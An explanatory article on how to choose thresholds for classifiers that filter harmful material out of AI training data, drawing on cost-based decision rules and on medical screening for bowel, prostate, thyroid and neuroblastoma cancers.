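# Setting thresholds for safety classifiers that filter AI training data

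## What a training-data filter decides and what its errors cost

Large language models and image generators learn first from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, images or other data that developers gather mostly from the public web. Some of this data is harmful, such as technical notes on dangerous viruses or photographs of child abuse. Developers who do not want a model to learn from such material filter the corpus before training. The filter is a word list or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts items into categories), and it determines which items stay out of the corpus.

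Filters make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the filter keeps, and a wrongful removal, or false positive, is a harmless item that it removes. Most filters score each item and remove those scoring above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more wrongful removals. Doctors make the same choice in medical screening when they decide which test result sends a patient for further tests, and they worked out much of the theory of thresholds decades before anyone filtered a web corpus.

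### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a language model. They first had an existing language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They then ran a simple text search for those terms across the whole corpus. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks and stayed in. The rest could go to a classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which estimated the probability that each document contained unsafe content. The filter removed documents that scored above the threshold.

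In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the classifier and removed every document in which the search found two or more terms, which took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A word list therefore also has a threshold, and a developer could raise this one from two terms to three to lose fewer documents. They say they erred towards over-filtering to keep misses low. The classifier used little computation, an estimated 0.83% of what went into training the model.

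Filters of this kind keep or remove whole documents, so removing a flagged document also removes any harmless paragraphs in it. For a medical filter examined in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), about half the text in the flagged documents was not medical.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate). Suppose also that the filter flags 95% of the harmful documents (its recall, which doctors call sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the harmless ones alone (its specificity). Each document falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the filter flags it.

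| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95,000 (correct removals) | 5,000 (misses) | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 (wrongful removals) | 989,901,000 (correctly kept) | 999,900,000 |

The filter catches 95,000 harmful documents but also removes about 10 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are really harmful, is 95,000 out of 10,094,000, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low because 1% of nearly a billion harmless documents is far more than 95% of a hundred thousand harmful ones. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts wrongful removals to about a million and raises precision to about 8.7%. Even at 99.99% specificity, slightly fewer than half of the flagged documents would be harmful.

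The original filter does well by another measure, contamination, which is the harmful share of the documents that remain after filtering. It cuts contamination from 100 documents per million to about 5 while removing 1% of the corpus.

Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a filter when harmful documents are rare. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, pointed out that when 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. In the billion-document corpus, a filter that removes nothing is 99.99% accurate, while the filter that catches 95,000 harmful documents is only 99% accurate.

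Trained people often misjudge numbers like these. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, gave pathologists an imaginary patient with a 99% chance of tumour A and a 1% chance of tumour B. They had to estimate the chance of tumour B after a positive result from a stain that is positive in 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours. The correct answer is 7.5%, which is easier to see by counting cases. Of 1,000 patients with the same initial odds, 10 have tumour B and 8 of those stain positive, as do 99 of the 990 with tumour A, so the chance is 8 in 107. The 43 consultants who answered gave estimates from 0 to 100%. Their median was close, at 10%, but a cluster of answers above 90% pulled the mean up to 29.7%. Galloway also recounts an older, informal survey by Eddy, in which about 95% of some 100 physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive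 mammogram near 75%, although the figures they had implied 7.7%.

In 2025, Amazon used a filter with even lower precision to scan public web data for known images of child sexual abuse before training its models. The tool turned each image into a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the codes of known abuse images. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items. The company removed them all and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, which makes precision 0.4%. According to Amazon's transparency report, the company scanned billions of items, so the tool wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in a thousand. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used "an over-inclusive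 threshold" to avoid missing anything (Bloomberg's story ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). Amazon's figures do not include recall, so we don't know how many misses the loose threshold prevented.

### The cost rule

Precision of 0.4% sounds like failure. Whether it is one depends on what each error costs.

Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a miss. Removing the document does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × C_FP. Keeping it does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper course when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

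p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a harmful document is as bad as removing a harmless one, the developer should remove a document only when it is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the cut-off falls to a 1/1,001 probability of being harmful, or about 0.1%. For example, removing 100 documents that each have a 1% chance of being harmful will, on average, discard 99 harmless documents and prevent one miss. Because that miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful removals, removing the documents is justified even at 1% precision.

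The rule comes from medicine. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, credit the single treatment threshold to work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives its classic form, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting C_FN for B and C_FP for H gives the same formula.

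*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs on the probability of disease for cases where a doctor can order another test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off and treats at once above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. A filter follows part of this logic when it passes most documents on a quick word search and sends the doubtful ones to a classifier.

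Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for machine learning and stressed its counterintuitive implication that it can be right to act as if an item belongs to one class when it more probably belongs to the other. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably honest. Elkan also warned against measuring the two costs from different baselines. One well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. A filter's costs need a common baseline too. Removing a document leaves the model in the same state whatever the document contained, so C_FP is the benefit the model would have gained from a harmless document, and C_FN is the damage a harmful one would have done, minus the benefit of anything useful it would also have taught. A virology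 paper, for instance, could do a lot of damage and also teach the model a lot that is useful.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinics have made little use of the rule because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones on which doctors act. They suggest that the original model may have left out the values of the person deciding. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, note that people can seldom state the costs of errors precisely. However, only the ratio of the two costs affects the cut-off, so people don't need to state each cost separately. Choosing a cut-off without naming a ratio still implies one, because any cut-off is the best choice for some ratio of costs, as Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*.

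### Choosing a point on the curve

A developer sets one threshold for the whole corpus and needs to know what each possible setting would do. Harmful documents tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Metz's method was to try many thresholds and plot the results, with recall on the vertical axis and the share of harmless items wrongly flagged (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A high threshold sits near the bottom left, where the filter flags almost nothing, and a low one near the top right, where it flags almost everything. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because the highest-scoring documents are the most likely to be harmful.

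Its slope at any point is the recall gained for each extra percentage point of harmless documents lost. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold by one small step. The number of extra harmful documents caught is proportional to the base rate times the gain in recall, and each one saves C_FN. The number of extra harmless documents lost is proportional to (1 − base rate) times the drop in specificity, and each one costs C_FP. Lowering the threshold pays until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

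slope = (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example of how strongly the base rate affects the best slope. Early detection of a cancer gives a patient an extra half a year of life, and a false alarm takes 0.05 years from a healthy person. If 10% of the population has the disease, the best slope is 0.90, which for the test in the example means 80% recall with 17% of healthy people flagged. If only 1% has it, and the test and the effects on patients stay the same, the best slope is 9.9, and recall should fall to 42% with 1% of healthy people flagged. In the billion-document corpus, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the best slope is about 10. If the two errors were equally harmful, it would be 9,999, and few classifiers have a curve that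 steep at any point.

The slope also shows why overall precision can mislead a developer who is choosing a threshold. Suppose that a classifier reaches a recall of 90% at a specificity of 99.9% and, with a lower threshold, a recall of 95% at a specificity of 99%. Precision at the lower threshold is about 0.9%, well above the 0.1% minimum under the cost rule. But lowering the threshold removed only 5,000 more harmful documents, along with about 9 million more harmless ones. Precision among those extra documents, the marginal precision, is under 0.06%. If missing a harmful document is 1,000 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the lower threshold avoids 5 million units of loss and adds 9 million, so the developer should have kept the higher threshold. Overall precision hides this because either threshold is far better than no filter. Under both the cost rule and the slope rule, the developer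 should stop lowering the threshold when marginal precision has fallen to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

### Who bears the costs

The two errors harm different people. Wrongful removals first harm the developer, who loses training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, traced web documents that were useful for factual questions. Of these, 35% had survived into the final corpus, 24% were in the raw data but were discarded during selection, and 41% had never been in the raw data. Filters had therefore discarded about two in five of the useful documents in the raw data. These filters selected for quality, not safety, but a safety filter that discards useful pages causes the same kind of loss. Better filtering also costs money. A larger classifier picked out valuable documents that a smaller one had rejected, but running it on the entire corpus would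 have taken more than 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, so the team placed cheaper filters in front of it.

Users experience the loss later, when they use a model that has learned less about whatever the filter removed. Misses mainly harm the public, including the possible victims of a weapon that a model helped someone make. Both kinds of error can harm the people whom the data depicts or describes. A photograph of abuse that the filter misses keeps circulating and may help a model produce similar images. If the filter wrongly removes pages by or about a group of people, the model learns less about them.

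Amazon's scan of its training data burdened NCMEC, a clearinghouse that passes cases to the police. NCMEC's statistics page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon in 2025 that "contained no actionable information". Amazon later retracted 1,093,671 of the reports as false positives. Removing a million items out of billions may have done little harm to the training data, but Amazon also reported each one to NCMEC without details of where the images had come from. Missing details would have made the genuine reports hard to use as well, so false positives explain only part of the damage.

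C_FP therefore depends on what happens to an item after a filter flags it, and research teams have set their thresholds accordingly. *DETER* (2026) describes a method for suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case medicine, by training the model against flagged documents. General documents flagged by mistake would damage abilities the developer wants to keep, so the team chose a strict threshold, at which 94% of flagged documents were truly medical but recall was only 51%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the researchers instead accepted low precision because they wanted a corpus nearly free of discussion about AI, to test how such discussion affects a model's behaviour. Their word list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and they called the approach "likely unsuitable for production training runs".

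A commercial developer is less neutral when it sets the threshold. Wrongful removals weaken its own product, while much of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company, so it has a reason to set C_FN too low. For illegal images it probably has the opposite incentive, because a miss can bring the company legal trouble and public disgrace.

### What the rule takes for granted

The cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that a fifth of the documents with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Scores can be miscalibrated just because harmful documents were far more common in the classifier's training examples than they are on the web. Elkan proved how to correct for this change in base rate. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a document is harmful. In a corpus where 1 document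 in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, and the probability of harm is about 1%. The correction holds only if the harmful and harmless documents in the corpus each resemble the training examples of the same class, which is hard to guarantee because the web is so varied.

Some classifiers do not give probabilities. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran an existing safety classifier that rated about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They treated a score of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 5.5% of the text. A score of 3 does not correspond to a fixed probability, so a developer would have to check by hand what share of the documents at each score is harmful before applying the cost rule. The team's main method keeps each flagged document in the corpus and adds a short moral comment to it, so a false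 alarm does little damage. It would do much more if a developer deleted documents based on the same scores. Badly calibrated scores may still put documents in roughly the right order, and for that case Elkan advised finding the threshold by experiment.

The rule also assumes that harm adds up item by item, so that ten misses do ten times the damage of one. That is doubtful for training data, though reasonable for most screening, where one patient's missed tumour does not affect the next patient. All the training documents feed into one model, so if fifty pages describe the same dangerous procedure, removing forty-nine of them may achieve very little, and the model may learn nothing from a single stray page in a billion. The harm from wrongful removals can be just as uneven. Losing 1% of a corpus at random is a much smaller loss than losing nearly everything it contains in one dialect. If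 harm behaves like this, C_FN is not a fixed number, and the right threshold depends on how much harmful material the filter leaves behind.

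## Bowel cancer screening in England: a threshold set against limited colonoscopies

England's bowel cancer screening programme publishes its threshold and forecasts of the effects of other thresholds. Every two years the National Health Service (NHS) posts a kit to people aged 50 to 74, who send back a small stool sample. A laboratory uses the faecal immunochemical test (FIT) to measure blood in the sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool (µg/g). Cancers often bleed, and so do some polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. People whose result is above the threshold are invited for further tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps.

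The amount of blood in a person's stool is an imperfect guide to whether they have bowel cancer. Li, Sharples and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening* that people with bowel cancer have on average 22 times as much as people of the same age and sex with a healthy bowel. But levels in the middle 80% of cancer patients range from 10 to 1,339 µg/g, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them also flags many healthy people.

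Unlike the older test, which gave only a positive or negative result, FIT gives a number, so each health service has to choose a threshold. When Li and colleagues wrote, Scotland used 80 µg/g, England 120 and Wales 150. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* reports that Sweden uses 40 for women and 80 for men, because women tend to have less blood in their samples and a single threshold finds fewer of their cancers. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* compares programmes in 30 countries, regions and provinces, whose thresholds run from 8.5 to 120. Among 100,000 people, of whom 700 have cancer, the highest threshold finds 389 cancers with 2,636 colonoscopies and the lowest finds 687 with 17,598. The extra 298 cancers take about 50 colonoscopies each to find, compared with fewer than 7 each for the first 389.

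### Why England began at 120

In June 2018 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, recommended an adjustable threshold that would move to 20 µg/g "when capacity allows" (*Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018*). NHS England had already announced that it would start at 120 µg/g. Bowel Cancer UK called that level "far from optimal" in *NHS England confirm new screening test to be introduced in England* (2017), but accepted that hospitals could not yet cope with a lower one. The test came into use in June 2019.

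The committee's advice drew on a model described by Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2022) in *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening*. They compared 60,221 combinations of threshold, age range and interval between tests, and valued each extra year of healthy life at £20,000. With unlimited colonoscopies, the best choice was a yearly test at 20 µg/g, the lowest threshold and shortest interval they tried. With 50,000 colonoscopies a year for people who test positive, the 20 best combinations had thresholds between 127 and 166 µg/g. With 90,000, the best thresholds were between 100 and 129 µg/g. All three cases used the same value for a year of healthy life and differed only in the supply of colonoscopies.

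They also advised using any new capacity to start screening at 50 before lowering the threshold. England finished extending screening to people in their fifties in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it would lower the threshold from 120 to 80. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers*, the change starts in February and is due to cover the whole country by March 2028. NHS England expects it to lead to 35% more screening colonoscopies. The rollout is gradual to give screening centres time to recruit staff, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation of bowel cancer screening* reports that the committee still regards 20 as the best threshold.

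A threshold therefore has to suit the capacity of the next stage. If colonoscopy clinics are full, a lower threshold lengthens the queue, and people with very high results wait behind people with marginal ones. The same can happen when a data filter passes doubtful documents to human reviewers or a slower classifier.

### What each lower threshold would find

Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, predicted the results of six thresholds for England's 2025 population, assuming that 5.8 million people complete the test. The table shows four of these thresholds. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many more people attend follow-up for each extra cancer found, compared with the row above.

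| Threshold (µg/g) | Positive tests | People attending follow-up | Cancers found | Perforated bowels | Bleeds | Extra attendances per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 78,522 | 6,292 | 86 | 47 | |
| 80 | 139,566 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 117 | 65 | 43 |
| 40 | 232,652 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 195 | 108 | 19 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 329 | 182 | 93 |

At a threshold of 120, doctors examine an average of 12.5 people for each cancer they find. Lowering it to 80 means examining about 28,300 more people to find 663 more cancers, or 43 people per extra cancer, but raises the overall average only to 15.4. In filter terms, overall precision falls from 8% to 6.5%, while marginal precision, the share of the additional people found to have cancer, is 2.3%. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 means examining 93 more people per extra cancer, a marginal precision of 1.1%.

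Injuries should also be compared with the extra cancers found at each step. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 adds 31 perforations, about one for every 21 extra cancers found. Lowering it from 40 to 20 adds 134, about one for every 10.

Follow-up can help people who turn out not to have cancer. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 would also let doctors find 2,017 more high-risk polyps, and removing them can prevent cancer. If finding a high-risk polyp counts as a success, this change means following up about 11 more people per additional success instead of 43, and lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 means following up 14 instead of 93. A filter's precision also depends heavily on whether its developer counts borderline documents as harmful.

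### How shaky the steps are

Oddly, the table shows that finding each extra cancer takes far fewer attendances when the threshold drops from 80 to 40 than when it drops from 120 to 80. The full set of thresholds shows an even odder pattern, with each extra cancer taking 76 attendances between 80 and 60 but only 13 between 60 and 40, almost as few as the average at 120. This would mean that people with less blood in their stool are more likely to have cancer, which is hard to believe.

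The likely cause is a shortage of data. England investigates only people above its threshold, so its records contain no colonoscopy results for anyone else. To predict what a lower threshold would find, Whyte and Sun used a 2014 pilot that had referred everyone with a result of at least 20. The pilot found 73 cancers, of which 65 were at 40 or above and 44 at 60 or above. The counts for 80 and 120 were missing, so Whyte and Sun interpolated them as 42 and 38. They then scaled up the number of cancers found at 120 in the same proportion. The figure of 663 extra cancers a year therefore depends on an estimated difference of four cancers in the pilot.

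Li and colleagues worked from an updated and cleaned version of the pilot data, and their counts look more plausible.

| Threshold (µg/g) | Positive tests in the pilot | Cancers found | Extra positive tests per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 576 | 43 | |
| 80 | 802 | 53 | 23 |
| 40 | 1,421 | 66 | 48 |
| 20 | 2,133 | 74 | 89 |

Here the number of colonoscopies per extra cancer found rises steadily, as it should when each step reaches people with less blood in their stool. The two sets of counts nearly agree at 20 and 40, but Li and colleagues' count of 53 cancers at 80 or above is inconsistent with Whyte and Sun's 44 at 60 or above. If the newer counts are right, the move to 80 will find roughly twice as many extra cancers as the official forecast. But the step from 120 to 80 rests on ten cancers, and chance could easily have made that five or eighteen. The last step takes around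 90 colonoscopies per extra cancer in both datasets, although that figure depends on only eight cancers.

The new rollout will provide better evidence. NHS England reports that eight early services found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps, but its announcement does not give the number of extra colonoscopies. To avoid a similar gap, developers of data filters should label a random sample of documents that score just below the threshold, as well as checking those the filter removes. This takes little extra work, and without it they would learn the filter's precision but not what a lower threshold would catch.

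Recall is harder to measure because the pilot did not look for cancers in people with results below 20, so their number has to be estimated. Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the results above 20, extended it downwards, and estimated about 90 cancers in total. On that estimate, a threshold of 120 catches 48% of cancers, 80 catches 59% and 20 catches 82%.

### Cancers found or deaths prevented

Counting the cancers found works for a single year, but it becomes misleading over a longer period. Li, Seedher and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of changes to the interscreening interval and faecal immunochemical test threshold*, modelled 100,000 people who take the test every two years for 15 years. At a threshold of 40, screening finds 1,246 cancers. At 20, it finds only 1,216, despite 19,217 more colonoscopies. It finds fewer because doctors remove more polyps early on, which prevents 550 cancers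 instead of 408.

Deaths prevented are a better measure than cancers found. Whyte and Sun warn that a count of cancers found does not show how many were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. In the same model, lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 takes about 125 extra colonoscopies for each extra death prevented, and lowering it from 40 to 20 takes about 218. Whyte and Sun predict that, once people have been screened from the age of 50 onwards, a threshold of 80 would mean 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year than a threshold of 120, and a threshold of 20 would mean 3,706 fewer. They describe these long-term predictions as highly uncertain.

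### How many false alarms a cancer is worth

The marginal figures show how many extra colonoscopies it takes to find each extra cancer, but someone still has to decide whether that many are worth doing. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) put this question to 75 patients and 50 health professionals in London. They asked about CT colonography, a scan of the bowel that, like FIT, sends people with a positive result for colonoscopy.

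Participants chose repeatedly between a standard scan, which finds 85% of cancers, and an enhanced scan, which finds 95%. Among 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, the enhanced scan finds one more. The researchers gradually lowered the enhanced scan's specificity until it produced 4,250 additional false positives for that one additional cancer. They told participants that a false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy and that 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. Each participant's exchange rate was the largest number of additional false positives they would accept to find the one additional cancer.

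The median professional accepted 1,250 false positives for one extra cancer found, and the median patient accepted 4,250. The patients' figure may be too low, because it was the largest trade on offer and 27 of the 72 patients with usable answers were willing to accept more. The overall median of 2,250 depends on the researchers' choice to give patients and professionals equal weight.

Under the cost rule, the professionals' rate justifies follow-up when the chance of cancer is above about 0.08%, and the patients' rate when it is above about 0.02%. Even lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 has a marginal precision of 1.1%, which is well above both figures.

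People may not really hold such extreme values. At 1 perforation in 500, the median patient was accepting eight or nine perforated bowels to find one cancer. Dennison, Wright and colleagues surveyed 1,018 British adults in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms* (2026) and found that about two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it had harms and no benefits. Some of Boone and colleagues' participants may likewise have favoured screening regardless of the numbers they were shown.

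Dennison and colleagues' survey also implies much lower exchange rates. It described the results of a lifetime of screening for 1,000 people and listed deaths separately from missed cancers. The published coefficients are heavily rounded, but they suggest that people would accept about 11 false positives to avoid one missed cancer and about 140 to prevent one death. At 140 per death, lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 is just about worthwhile. Lowering it from 40 to 20 is doubtful, at about 218 colonoscopies per death prevented, though the value people place on preventing cancer could justify it. Whether a threshold of 20 seems worthwhile can therefore depend on how a survey is worded.

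Boone and colleagues asked whose values should count but did not answer. Professionals understand the tests better, but patients undergo them and pay for them as taxpayers.

England's threshold reflects a limited supply of colonoscopies, so it doesn't directly show how much the NHS values finding a cancer. By staying at 120 µg/g, the NHS passed up extra cancers that would each have taken somewhere between 23 and 43 referrals to find. Taken alone, this seems to imply that it values finding a cancer at least 29 times less than the median professional in the experiment did. But the participants did not have to take colonoscopies away from anyone else, and the NHS did. Its clinics also examine patients with symptoms, whom English guidelines refer at just 10 µg/g because they are more likely to have cancer. When clinics are full, a false positive delays one of those patients. A developer who publishes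 a threshold should therefore state both the exchange rate behind it and any limit on reviewers or computing power. Otherwise, outsiders may mistake a shortage for a judgement about harm.

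## Prostate, thyroid and neuroblastoma screening: finding disease that would have done no harm

England's forecasts for bowel screening count every confirmed cancer as a success. But some cancers grow so slowly or start so late in life that the patient dies of something else before having symptoms. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient if it had gone undetected. The patient gains nothing from the diagnosis and may be harmed by the treatment.

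A false positive differs from overdiagnosis because the patient does not have the disease. Both occurred in the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), which measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose blood level tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. According to Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025), 16% of men had a raised level at their first test, and biopsies found cancer in only 24% of those. The rest were false positives, which the biopsies corrected. But some of the men with confirmed cancer would never have had symptoms, and a biopsy could not reliably identify them. Their diagnoses count as correct when precision is calculated, so a test with 100% precision could still harm patients without helping any.

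### Measuring overdiagnosis

Doctors can rarely tell whether a particular patient is overdiagnosed, because treatment prevents them from seeing what would have happened without it. Researchers therefore compare a group that is offered screening with a similar group that is not. The screened group has more diagnoses at first, partly because screening finds some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms (this interval is called the lead time). After screening stops, the same kinds of cancer are gradually diagnosed in the unscreened group and its total begins to catch up, but any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

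Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on how long researchers follow the men. CAP, a British trial, randomly assigned general practices so that 195,912 men received an invitation to a single PSA test and 219,445 did not. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, divided the excess diagnoses in the invited group by the number of cancers that the test had found. After five years the excess was about 80% of those cancers, and anyone who stopped counting then might have concluded that 80% were overdiagnosed. After ten years the excess was 40%. After 15 years, 7.08% of invited men and 6.94% of the others had a diagnosis. The test had found cancer in 1.19% of invited men, so the excess was 0.14/1.19, or about 12%.

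The 12% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 27%. It could fall further if the unscreened group is still catching up. It could also be too low, because some men in that group arranged their own PSA tests. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that correcting for this would raise the figure to 20% in an extreme case.

Overdiagnosis also depends on the patient's age, since an older man is more likely to die of something else first. Brentnall and colleagues project that when screening finds cancer in a man aged 50, there is a 16% chance that it would otherwise have stayed undetected for the next 15 years. With the same test and threshold, the chance is 32% at 70 and 58% at 80.

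Short follow-up exaggerates overdiagnosis, so some researchers try to shorten the wait by estimating the lead time and subtracting its effect. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* reports that this reduced an excess of 36.2% to 4.6% in an Italian breast screening programme. In *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) objected to a similar correction in a study of Swedish data. Including cancers that would never have caused symptoms makes the average lead time too long, and the correction then removes real overdiagnosis from the estimate. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* reports that published estimates range from under 5% to around 50%.

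### The European prostate trial after 23 years

ERSPC randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries to be invited for repeated PSA tests or not. After a median of 23 years, Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) found 13% fewer prostate cancer deaths in the screening group. Screening had prevented one such death for every 456 men invited and every 12 diagnosed. At 16 years the figures had been 628 and 18.

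The 12 are diagnoses beyond those in the control group. Scheerders, in *Long-term results*, reports 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men. One death prevented per 456 men is about 2.2 per 1,000, which gives the ratio of 12 to 1. Roobol told Scheerders that at least half of the extra cancers would probably have caused no symptoms, which makes six or more overdiagnosed men for each death prevented. If all 456 men attended, about 55 would also have a false alarm at the first test alone, with a raised PSA level but no cancer found on biopsy.

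The ratio improved because the harms of screening come early and the benefits come late. A man can become incontinent or impotent soon after treatment for a cancer that might have killed him 15 years later. The number of extra diagnoses also falls as more men in the control group are diagnosed. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that when the trial first published results in 2009, after nine years, 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group had a diagnosis. That is 34 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men, compared with 27 at 23 years. Brentnall and colleagues point out that the latest figure may still be too high, because the men had their last screening test a median of only eight years before the analysis.

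The 2009 report put the reduction in prostate cancer deaths at 20%, compared with the current 13%. Tampere University notes that the protection largely disappears within nine years of the last test. The early results made screening look more effective in relative terms than it does now, but also more harmful per death prevented. The improvement from 18 to 12 is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 12 runs from 8 to 26.

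Derek Rosario, a urologist who advises the UK National Screening Committee, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data* that about half the men in each group had died, with no discernible difference in deaths from all causes. This is weak evidence against screening, because screening prevented prostate cancer deaths in 0.22% of men in the trial, and a difference that small is hard to see among so many deaths.

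### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics sold an ultrasound scan of it as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the medical records of 5,796 patients sampled from the national cancer registry. Between 1999 and 2008, new thyroid cancer cases rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people a year, while the death rate stayed stable. Tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase, and the share of cancers recorded as found by screening rose from 15% to 56%.

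A flat death rate does not prove overdiagnosis on its own, because dangerous cancers could have become more common while screening saved just enough lives to hide the increase. Two further findings make this unlikely. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared 16 regions and found that those with more screening had many more cases (a correlation of 0.77) but no clear difference in deaths (−0.08, with a very wide margin of error). Then, as public concern about overdiagnosis grew, new cases fell faster than they probably would have in a real epidemic. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, which calculates rates on a different basis, reports a fall from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, with no matching change in deaths.

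Most of these patients had surgery. About two-thirds had their whole thyroid removed and needed lifelong hormone replacement, according to The ASCO Post. Among more than 15,000 who had an operation, 11% became deficient in the hormone that controls calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* raises the opposite worry, that doctors may have begun to overlook dangerous tumours. Among 434,228 patients, mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. But mortality could also have risen because doctors diagnosed fewer harmless tumours. The remaining patients would then be sicker on average, and a larger share of them would die even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

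### Neuroblastoma in Japan, Quebec and Germany

The same arithmetic had made screening for neuroblastoma look successful. Neuroblastoma is a childhood tumour of nerve tissue, and most cases release substances that a laboratory can measure in urine. Kyoto began testing infants in 1973. Researchers found that survival among patients there rose from 17.1% to 72.2%, and Japan extended the test nationwide in the mid-1980s (Katanoda 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*).

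Many neuroblastomas in infants shrink without treatment. Suppose that 10 children have dangerous tumours and 8 of them die, so the survival rate is 20%. If screening finds another 20 children with harmless tumours, 22 of the 30 patients survive and the rate rises to 73%, although the same 8 children die. To learn whether screening saves lives, researchers have to count deaths among all children, not just among patients.

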